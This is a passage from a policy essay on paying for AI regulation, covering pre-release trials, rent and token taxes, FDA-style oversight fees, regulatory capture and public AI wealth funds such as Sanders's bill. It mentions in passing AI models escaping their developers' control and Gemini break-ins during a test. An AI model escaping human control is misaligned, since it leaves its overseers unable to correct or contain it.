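A tax of $200 a user, charged in advance, would stop the release. But a trial might show that the model is safe, so the tax would also have to lead to a trial of the right size. Each trial user would cost the developer $100, the difference between the tax and the price. The optimistic developer is almost sure that the trial will clear the model, so it would pay for a larger trial than a developer who shared the regulator's doubts, perhaps 15,000 users instead of 10,000. The regulator could correct for this by taxing optimists more, but it cannot see what developers believe, and they would all claim to be worried to avoid the higher tax.

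Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that an ordinary tax per user cannot produce the best outcome. In their model, however, a simple tax does work once the trial is over. The regulator sets it at zero if the release would do more good than harm, and otherwise takes all the revenue, which amounts to a ban. They also note that Joshua Gans, using a model without hidden beliefs, found in 2025 that taxes charged in advance can work.

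### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* proposes limiting the number of users directly instead. If the regulator thinks the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the developer may sell to everyone. Otherwise the regulator decides how many people may take part in a trial, studies the results, and then either approves the release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. Even the most optimistic company cannot exceed the limit, so the developer's beliefs no longer matter. The rule also works for a company that could never pay for the damage.

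Financial regulators and agencies that oversee self-driving cars already run trials of this kind. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic, which released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about the risks first.

Their model suits ordinary harms better than disasters, because it assumes that harm grows with the number of users and that a developer can take a release back. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the best policy there is simply to allow or forbid the release. A trial with 10,000 honest users may also provide no evidence of what one terrorist could do. A limit on users would not have prevented Gemini's break-ins either, which happened during a test.

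The model also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. A regulator that was too pessimistic would block useful products, and the developer, who may know the system better, could not stop it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for actual damage works well when they know much more than regulators, both sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment.

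American proposals differ over whether uncertainty about a model's safety should delay its release. The three serious frontier AI bills in Congress are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalize what the Trump administration already does.

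Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A regulator that was merely unsure about a model's risk could therefore keep it off the market under the MONITOR Act but not under Anthropic's bill.

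### Taxing rent and sparing the normal return

Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could raise money if AI greatly reduced the income people earn from work. They set aside taxes meant to correct harms. For capital, they advise taxing economic rent heavily and, for now, mostly leaving the normal return alone, since only a tax on the normal return discourages investment.

It is hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. In the earlier venture, investors who need a 10 per cent return put up $100 million for a one in ten chance of $1.1 billion. If the government took 40 per cent of the winner's $1 billion profit and gave the losers nothing, the winner would keep $700 million. The venture would then be worth $70 million on average, so those investors would not put $100 million into it.

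A cash-flow tax solves this problem by treating losses and gains alike. The government pays 40 per cent of the investment when the company makes it and takes 40 per cent of whatever comes back. The investor puts in $60 million for a one in ten chance of $660 million, which is worth $66 million on average, so the expected return is still 10 per cent. The tax office does not need to know the odds. If success paid $1.5 billion, the government would also collect 40 per cent of the extra $400 million, which is rent, and the investor would still want to go ahead.

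The government would have to pay companies in years when they lost money, though. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion. A 40 per cent refund on that loss would cost taxpayers about $4.4 billion, which few politicians would defend. A tax without refunds would be easier to pass, but it would discourage newcomers most, because an established company can set the losses on one project against the profits on another.

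Share prices already reflect much of the expected rent from AI, so a rent tax announced now would cost the people who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 as well as the founders. It would not touch the money the founders have already received from selling shares. A surprise tax on existing wealth cannot discourage past investments, but Korinek and Lockwood still think it impractical, partly because investors would fear another one.

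Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried about taxing capital. Governments already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, whatever the theory recommends. He suggests they do so because these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that may outweigh the investment they discourage. The argument becomes stronger if the owners of AI grow very rich. It supports taxing those who benefit without first separating rent from normal return. But because legitimacy is hard to measure, the argument gives little guidance on how high the tax should be.

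Weinzierl would put displaced workers first. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same cash transfer, but Weinzierl would rather subsidise work, including work that has personal meaning but little market value.

### Token taxes now, compute taxes later

Several proposals would tax tokens, the short pieces of text in which AI companies measure their output. Korinek and Lockwood would tax them only when the buyer is the final consumer. An accounting firm, for example, might be able to do a job for $95 with AI or $100 with older software. A 10 per cent token tax would raise the cost of using AI to $104.50, so the firm would choose the older software. The job would then use $5 more in resources than necessary, and the government would collect nothing. A tax on the customer's final bill, like the value-added taxes in most rich countries, would not change the firm's choice.

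The answer is less clear if the $100 alternative is a human worker. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued elsewhere that when compensating people who lose out is costly, a tax on labour-replacing technology can be worth the inefficiency it causes, because it steers companies towards tools that help workers. They expect such a tax to stop working once AI has made most labour worth very little.

A token tax on final use would raise little money today. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on AI services in 2025, so a 10 per cent tax would have raised about $1.4 billion. Businesses do much of the spending on AI, and a government can tax the value they create by taxing what they sell. The United States has no general federal sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes with a single tax on consumption would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

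They would mostly postpone taxes on compute, the chips and machines that AI runs on, because such taxes discourage investment. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, a consumption tax can raise the money instead. That would change if AI systems came to produce most of the value and used much of it for their own purposes, because taxes on wages and consumption would then not reach most of the economy.

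Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's task in that future to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves a smaller tree for later. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. In one example where people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, the rate rises to about 11 per cent. Weinzierl doubts that the idea makes sense if AI systems have escaped human control, since it is unclear why they would let anybody tax them.

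The case for waiting is only about revenue. If training with more chips makes a disaster more likely, the purpose of the tax is to discourage that investment. A tax on all chips would still be crude, because it would charge as much for a chip that serves customers as for one that trains a frontier model. A charge on large training runs would target the risk more directly, but would bring back the problem of companies staying just under the limit.

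### What lawmakers have proposed

All three frontier bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The regulator will depend on annual funding from Congress unless the final law lets it charge developers. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the existing testing centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's regular budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money after authorising it.

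The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That bill would require developers to undergo outside verification. If they hire the verifiers themselves, they will pay for part of their oversight without any tax, but each verifier will want to keep its customer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with roughly five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release can be enforced only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. An agency with too few testers would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined.

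Fines are a poor substitute for a budget. The June draft included penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the maximum fine would have been about 0.5 per cent of its daily revenue. Faivre and Cen worry that companies may come to treat a tax as the price of continuing as before, and a fine this small could have the same effect.

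New York has come closest to charging AI companies for oversight. Its RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. Amendments passed in 2026 appear to let the department recover the office's costs from large frontier developers in the same way. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the RAISE Act for at least three years, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

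The EU budget funds the AI Office, and the EU's AI Act does not charge developers of general-purpose models for it. The Act does allow fines on those developers of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Makers of some high-risk products, such as certain medical devices, pay independent bodies to assess the products, and the Act requires those bodies to charge small firms less.

The EU charges very large online platforms a supervision fee under the Digital Services Act. The fee cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide profit, so platforms that reported losses have paid nothing, and OpenAI would owe nothing under the same formula. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act.

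Other American proposals would raise money for the general costs of AI. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Senator Mark Warner's bill would let data centres keep their tax benefits only if they met efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Losing this subsidy would act as a corrective charge on inefficient data centres.

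A tax can pass the Senate with fewer votes than a licensing law would normally need. The Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The president can still veto a tax bill.

### What drug, tobacco and bank regulators charge

Companies that want to sell a new medicine in the United States help pay for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, whether or not the agency approved the drug. Fees cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's spending on human medicines. A small company usually pays nothing for its first application.

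The FDA's fee for drug applications is the closest precedent for funding AI tests before release, because the company pays when it asks for permission and the fee grows with the regulator's work. If six developers each submitted four models a year at $4.7 million per model, the fees would raise about $113 million, enough for the budget in the June draft. An AI regulator would also have to monitor models after release, so it would need a yearly fee too, like the one the FDA charges on approved drugs.

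Faivre and Cen use tobacco as their example. The FDA's tobacco centre collects $712 million a year from manufacturers and importers, who split the sum by market share. The total does not fall when people smoke less, so the centre has no financial interest in smoking, unlike the states that rely on payments from the tobacco settlement. But the law listed the products whose makers had to pay, so e-cigarette makers paid nothing towards the cost for years after the FDA began to regulate their products in 2016. A law that listed today's kinds of AI model could go out of date much faster.

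Banks also pay for their supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks in the United States, gets most of its funding from fees that rise with a bank's size, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raises nearly all of its budget from the firms it regulates. Size is a reasonable guide to how much work a bank makes for its supervisor, but it is a worse guide for AI companies, because a small one can release a powerful model.

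### Prices, borders and small firms

Who ends up paying depends on the kind of charge. If all the main rivals had to pay a fee, they would pass most of it on to their customers, but an oversight fee is too small for this to matter much. A 10 per cent token tax could add up to $2 a month to a $20 subscription, and Faivre and Cen warn that such costs may fall on poorer users and on small companies that build their products on somebody else's model. A tax on rent is harder to pass on, because a company already charges the price that earns it the most, and that price is still the most profitable if the government takes 40 per cent of the profit.

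Developers can train models in another country and report their profits there, but they cannot easily move their customers. A local charge such as Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity gives operators some reason to build in another state. A fee on every company that sells in a country avoids this problem. The FDA charges a Swiss drugmaker the same as an American one, and an AI regulator could do the same. But a sales-based fee would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use, or gave it away.

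Most proposals exempt small firms. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft covered only frontier developers with revenue above $50 million a year. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test is useful because it covers well-funded start-ups that have not sold anything yet.

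Thresholds like these suit an oversight fee, since a new company should not have to pay millions of dollars before it has customers. They suit a corrective tax less well, because the tax is supposed to depend on how dangerous a firm is, and a firm just below the threshold may be as dangerous as one just above it. A company near the threshold could also split in two to avoid the tax. Faivre and Cen think taxes have an advantage over new safety rules for small firms, because every company already knows how to file a tax return, while new rules may force it to hire lawyers and consultants.

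### Regulators that depend on the companies they charge

A regulator funded by fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. The usual example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks. Its largest payer, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of its budget. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and came under the office's supervision, which added to its income. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

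An AI regulator would have even fewer payers. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget. The FDA has a milder version of the problem. Its fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with drugmakers over how fast it will review their products. Patients also want quick decisions, but companies that pay for a service will press for the parts of it they value.

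Congress could remove much of this pressure by setting the total itself and dividing it among developers by a formula. Each developer would owe its share whatever the regulator decided about its models, and none could switch to a different regulator, as Countrywide did. Developers could still lobby for a lower total, and Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more pay lower tax rates. Public funding would instead make the regulator depend on the government of the day, and the US government has already kept the American testing centre from publishing its results.

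## Would public ownership of AI shares even out gains and costs?

A government could take shares in AI companies instead of collecting taxes and fees from them every year. It would hold the shares in a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the public budget. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should make AI companies hand over half of their stock to such a fund, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). No such fund exists, and no law requires a company to contribute to one.

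### The windfall clause

The oldest proposal, from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), is that AI companies promise, before they have a serious prospect of enormous profits, to give away part of any they earn. It involves neither shares nor the government. A company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of profit between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of any profit above that. World output is around $120 trillion, so a company would start paying once its profit exceeded about $120 billion a year. The combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is less than that.

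In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion under the clause, just under a tenth of its profit. The clause costs little at first because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of reaching them, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at about $650 million, roughly one and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They expect courts to allow the clause because judges look at what a gift was likely to cost when the directors approved it, which here would be small.

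The clause would bind only companies that signed it, and no frontier company is known to have done so. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is similar, because the board can add shares to it as the company's value rises.

### OpenAI's offer

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in AI-driven growth (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

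In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of its shares, then worth about $43 billion. The Decoder adds that all the leading American developers would put 5 per cent into a shared fund modelled on Alaska's, and that the talks had lasted more than a year but were still "conceptual". According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

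### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax that companies pay in shares. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones for the fund, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

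The tax would reach well beyond the frontier companies. The U.S. Senate text covers any company with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots or large AI models. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. Read literally, this rule would stop Amazon, which also runs an online shop, from holding Anthropic shares.

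Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate, with at most four from one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint representatives to company boards. Those representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even against the interests of other shareholders. The fund would receive shares of every class, so at Anthropic it would get a Class F share matching the one that gives the founders control of the general vote. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a decision but could not pass one alone.

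Sanders is the bill's only sponsor. It went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action by August. Unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

### What Trump has said

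Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in February 2025, but an executive order cannot create one, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. In June 2026 Trump described public stakes in AI companies as a "partnership with the American public". Fortune (2026) reported that his commerce secretary favoured a national fund, while his treasury secretary wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are tax-favoured investment accounts for children.

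Around the start of October, Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had not discussed the idea with his administration by July. On 23 November, Trump said he would have loved a government stake in Nvidia but did not want to be sued, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

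These remarks have no legal effect. But the administration acquired its stakes in other companies without asking Congress, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, so it might try to strike a deal with a single AI company the same way.

### How Alaska and Norway turn oil into income

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund, which dates from 1976. Managers invest the money in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state can draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, and the legislature divides that money between the budget and residents.

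Schena puts the fund at $91 billion, or about $123,000 for each Alaskan. This year's dividend is $1,200, about 1 per cent of that amount. It was more than $3,200 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

Norway's government puts all of its net oil and gas income into its fund and invests the money entirely abroad. It aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year on average, roughly what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. Prospect values the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies.

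DeHaven objects to the comparison because Norway and Alaska already owned or controlled the resource that paid for their funds, whereas AI shares belong to founders, staff and investors. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from the writing, art and code of millions of people. That argument supports some public claim, but it does not justify choosing 50 per cent over 5.

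The oil funds also reduce risk by diversifying, which an AI fund would not do. Alaska sells its oil and buys many other assets, so its income depends less on the oil price as the fund grows. An AI fund would begin with shares in a few companies in one industry, and Sanders intends his fund to keep them.

Oil also brings in cash, but shares do so only if the company pays dividends or the fund sells. Anthropic and OpenAI pay no dividends, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta pay about 1 per cent of their share value a year or less. Sanders's bill allows annual payouts of 5 per cent of the fund's value, but no payout may require selling shares.

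The fund would therefore have to borrow, sell shares anyway, or press companies to pay out money they now spend on chips. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal Sanders's bill puts into practice, expect the fund to sell some shares regularly.

### What each American would get

The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?* values 5 per cent of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) at around $800 billion. The table divides that sum among 340 million US residents, assuming the fund pays out 4 per cent a year. The last row compares the payout with total American pay, which Prospect puts at almost $12 trillion.

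| | 5 per cent stake | 50 per cent stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the fund | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| Value per resident | $2,350 | $23,500 |
| Yearly payout | $32 billion | $320 billion |
| Yearly payout per resident | $94 | $941 |
| Payout compared with all US pay | 0.3% | 2.7% |

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises more than $1,000 a person because it assumes a 5 per cent payout from a slightly smaller fund.

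The 5 per cent fund would pay an average household of two and a half people about $235 a year, more than the $160 or so that data centres may have added to a household's yearly electricity bill in Ohio. It would do almost nothing for a 23-year-old who loses $40,000 because a company did not hire beginners. If the same $32 billion were split among only 1.5 million people, one for each missing office job, each would get about $21,000. Equal payments are simple and popular, but most of the money goes to people who have not lost a job.

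In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke describe OpenAI's plan as a trust that would sell its shares over ten years and then close. If it sold a tenth of them each year while prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $410 per person per year for a decade. A plan to sell everything and close is hard to reconcile with the report that Alaska is the model, since Alaska's fund keeps its capital.

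All these sums depend on share prices. If Nvidia made up a third of the $800 billion, the fall in its share price in autumn 2026 would alone have cost the fund about $127 billion, or four years of payouts. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel stake, which was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in October, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

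Hill and Menke would spread the risk by having the government borrow $200 billion a month for ten years and buy broad index funds. They expect $21 trillion to remain after the government repays the $24 trillion, but that figure leaves out the interest. At the rates they assume, 10 per cent on shares and 4.5 per cent on the debt, the shares would be worth about $40 trillion and the debt would have grown to about $30 trillion, leaving a gain of about $10 trillion. Taxpayers would still owe the debt if shares fell.

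### Why take shares and not cash

The value of a public stake rises and falls with the company's value, so nobody has to measure the company's profit. A tax on profits would have collected little from Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, because both lost money over the year to September, but 5 per cent of Anthropic's issued shares was worth $55 billion at the offer price. The tax office would not have to agree with the company on a valuation either, because it would receive 5 per cent of the shares whatever their price.

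Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that governments collect taxes only in cash out of habit, while the very rich hold their wealth in stock. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. The court treated the shells as "ordinary articles of commerce", and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think shares are too. A company could pay a tax in shares without spending any cash, and the cost would fall mainly on its existing shareholders. The two professors also see the shares as some compensation for the writing and data that companies used to train their models, often without consent.

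The oyster case may not cover the Sanders bill, because Maryland took part of a product and the bill would take half the ownership of a company. Companies would probably argue in court that taking the shares is a direct tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, unless they are taxes on income. The bill calls the measure an excise on "AI activity", perhaps to get around that rule.

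A stake would also pay most when AI companies were doing best, which could be when many workers' wages had fallen. If the six companies quadrupled in value because their systems had taken over much of the country's office work, the yearly payment would rise from $94 to $376 with the 5 per cent fund, and to about $3,760 with the 50 per cent fund. Private insurers do not sell cover against that kind of fall in wages.

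Public ownership of AI shares insures people against losing their jobs only if AI companies keep the gains. If rivals copy each other and prices fall towards cost, as happened with most of the innovations Nordhaus studied, people could lose their jobs while AI shares did not rise in value. They would then need support paid for by ordinary taxes.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reject a voluntary deal between Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because they expect the company to want lighter regulation in return for the shares. They also expect the public to get nonvoting shares under a contract that any later administration could cancel.

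### The regulator as owner

The government already influences when OpenAI can release its models, and Axios notes that owning part of the company would give it a vested interest in those decisions. Suppose a safety rule would lower the value of all six companies by 10 per cent. A government with a 5 per cent stake in each would lose $80 billion on paper. If it owned half of each company, it would lose $800 billion, and every resident's yearly payment would drop by $94.

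Washington already has an interest in company profits because it taxes them at 21 per cent, and a 5 per cent stake would add much less than that. But nobody receives a cheque that shrinks when corporate tax receipts fall, whereas people who got a yearly payment from AI shares would have a personal reason to oppose a rule that cut it. Prospect points to Norway, which has kept issuing Arctic oil and gas licences despite its environmental record, and suggests that Altman may see 5 per cent as a low price for protection from regulation.

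Sanders wants public ownership for the opposite reason, to give the public "the ability to slow [AI] down". The fund's representatives could vote for a pause that cost shareholders money, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits over that vote. In Gan's model of three companies racing to develop AI, the risk falls most when a common rule binds all three. An owner with half the votes at every developer would be well placed to arrange such a rule.

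However, the bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competitors, and a joint slowdown would probably break that rule. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every representative has the same instructions, and fears that this would reduce competition. That is a good reason to worry about prices, but the public would want some coordination on safety when companies are racing.

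A stake without votes would hardly change how a company behaves. The company that could earn $10 billion by hurrying, at an expected loss to itself of $1 billion, would still hurry if the public owned half of it, because its private owners would weigh a gain of $5 billion against an expected loss of $500 million.

Public ownership would also give the government another reason to rescue a failing AI company. Sanders's bill bars using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could approve other money, and millions of people expecting a payment would want it to. His office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in their value. The public would not have paid for its shares, but it would still bear half of any such fall, and lose income that Congress might already have promised.

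Companies outside the scheme could suffer too. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in some of the teams. If it owned part of OpenAI alone, every federal contract OpenAI won would look suspect. If it owned part of all six companies, start-ups and open-weight developers would face rivals whose success enriched the government.

Whoever controlled the fund would also control a great deal of money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare Sanders's commission to the Federal Reserve, because the president could remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court has weakened such protections in recent years. The government's current holdings have much less protection. Mint quotes an analyst who says they have "no chief investment officer", and Schena finds no rule directing income from AI shares to people harmed by AI. Trump personally holds Nvidia shares, although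 the White House says outside institutions manage them.

### What the tax would do to new investment

Sanders calls his tax one-time, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion, half of it owned by the fund, needs $100 million for a new project. It sells new shares to investors and gives the fund the same number for free. If the project is worth exactly what it costs, the fund gains $50 million and the existing private owners lose $50 million. They would break even only if the project were worth $200 million. The company would therefore turn down some worthwhile projects or borrow the money instead. Borrowing creates no new shares but makes bankruptcy more likely.

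Investors would pay less for shares in start-ups because the fund would take half of each company once its AI revenue passed $200 million. A gift of 5 per cent of a company's shares, with no claim on later shares, would avoid most of these effects, although investors might wonder whether the government would ask again.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. To prevent this, the bill would still tax a company as American after it moves if most of its owners stay the same or it is still run from the United States. But the bill would not stop founders from starting new companies abroad.

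### A fund that shrinks in a disaster

AI shares rise when AI does well and fall after a disaster, so a fund of them would share the gains without covering the losses. Suppose one of the six companies caused $5 trillion of damage. The fund's stake in that company would be worthless, and its shares in the other five would probably fall too. Even if the $800 billion fund kept its full value, it would cover only 16 per cent of the damage. The public would bear most of the loss and also lose its yearly payment.

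The fund could reduce this problem by gradually selling AI shares and buying other assets, as Alaska did with its oil money. But its value would then rise less if AI companies took over a large part of the economy, so it would be worse insurance for people whose wages fell. A government that wants money ready for a disaster needs another source, such as a levy kept in safe bonds or a pool that can collect money from the companies afterwards.

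### People outside the United States

According to the findings in Sanders's bill, AI draws on "humanity's collective intelligence" and its wealth "must benefit humanity". But the bill would pay only people in the United States, and OpenAI's proposal also refers to citizens. In October, Elon Musk likewise promised "every kid in America" one of his SpaceX shares, worth about $10.5 billion in all, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thanks Elon Musk for His 'Incredible Generosity'* (2026). A Kenyan whose writing helped to train a model, or whose local hospital lost its records in an AI-assisted attack, would get nothing from any of these plans.

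If the $800 billion fund belonged to everyone in the world, each person's part would be worth about $98, and a 4 per cent payout would give them about $4 a year. O'Keefe and colleagues say a main advantage of the windfall clause over most taxes is that it can pay out across borders. Other governments can also buy AI shares themselves, but only if they have savings to invest. Norway's fund already owns stock in Nvidia and Microsoft, and Schena lists Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among the countries that have begun to plan AI-focused funds.
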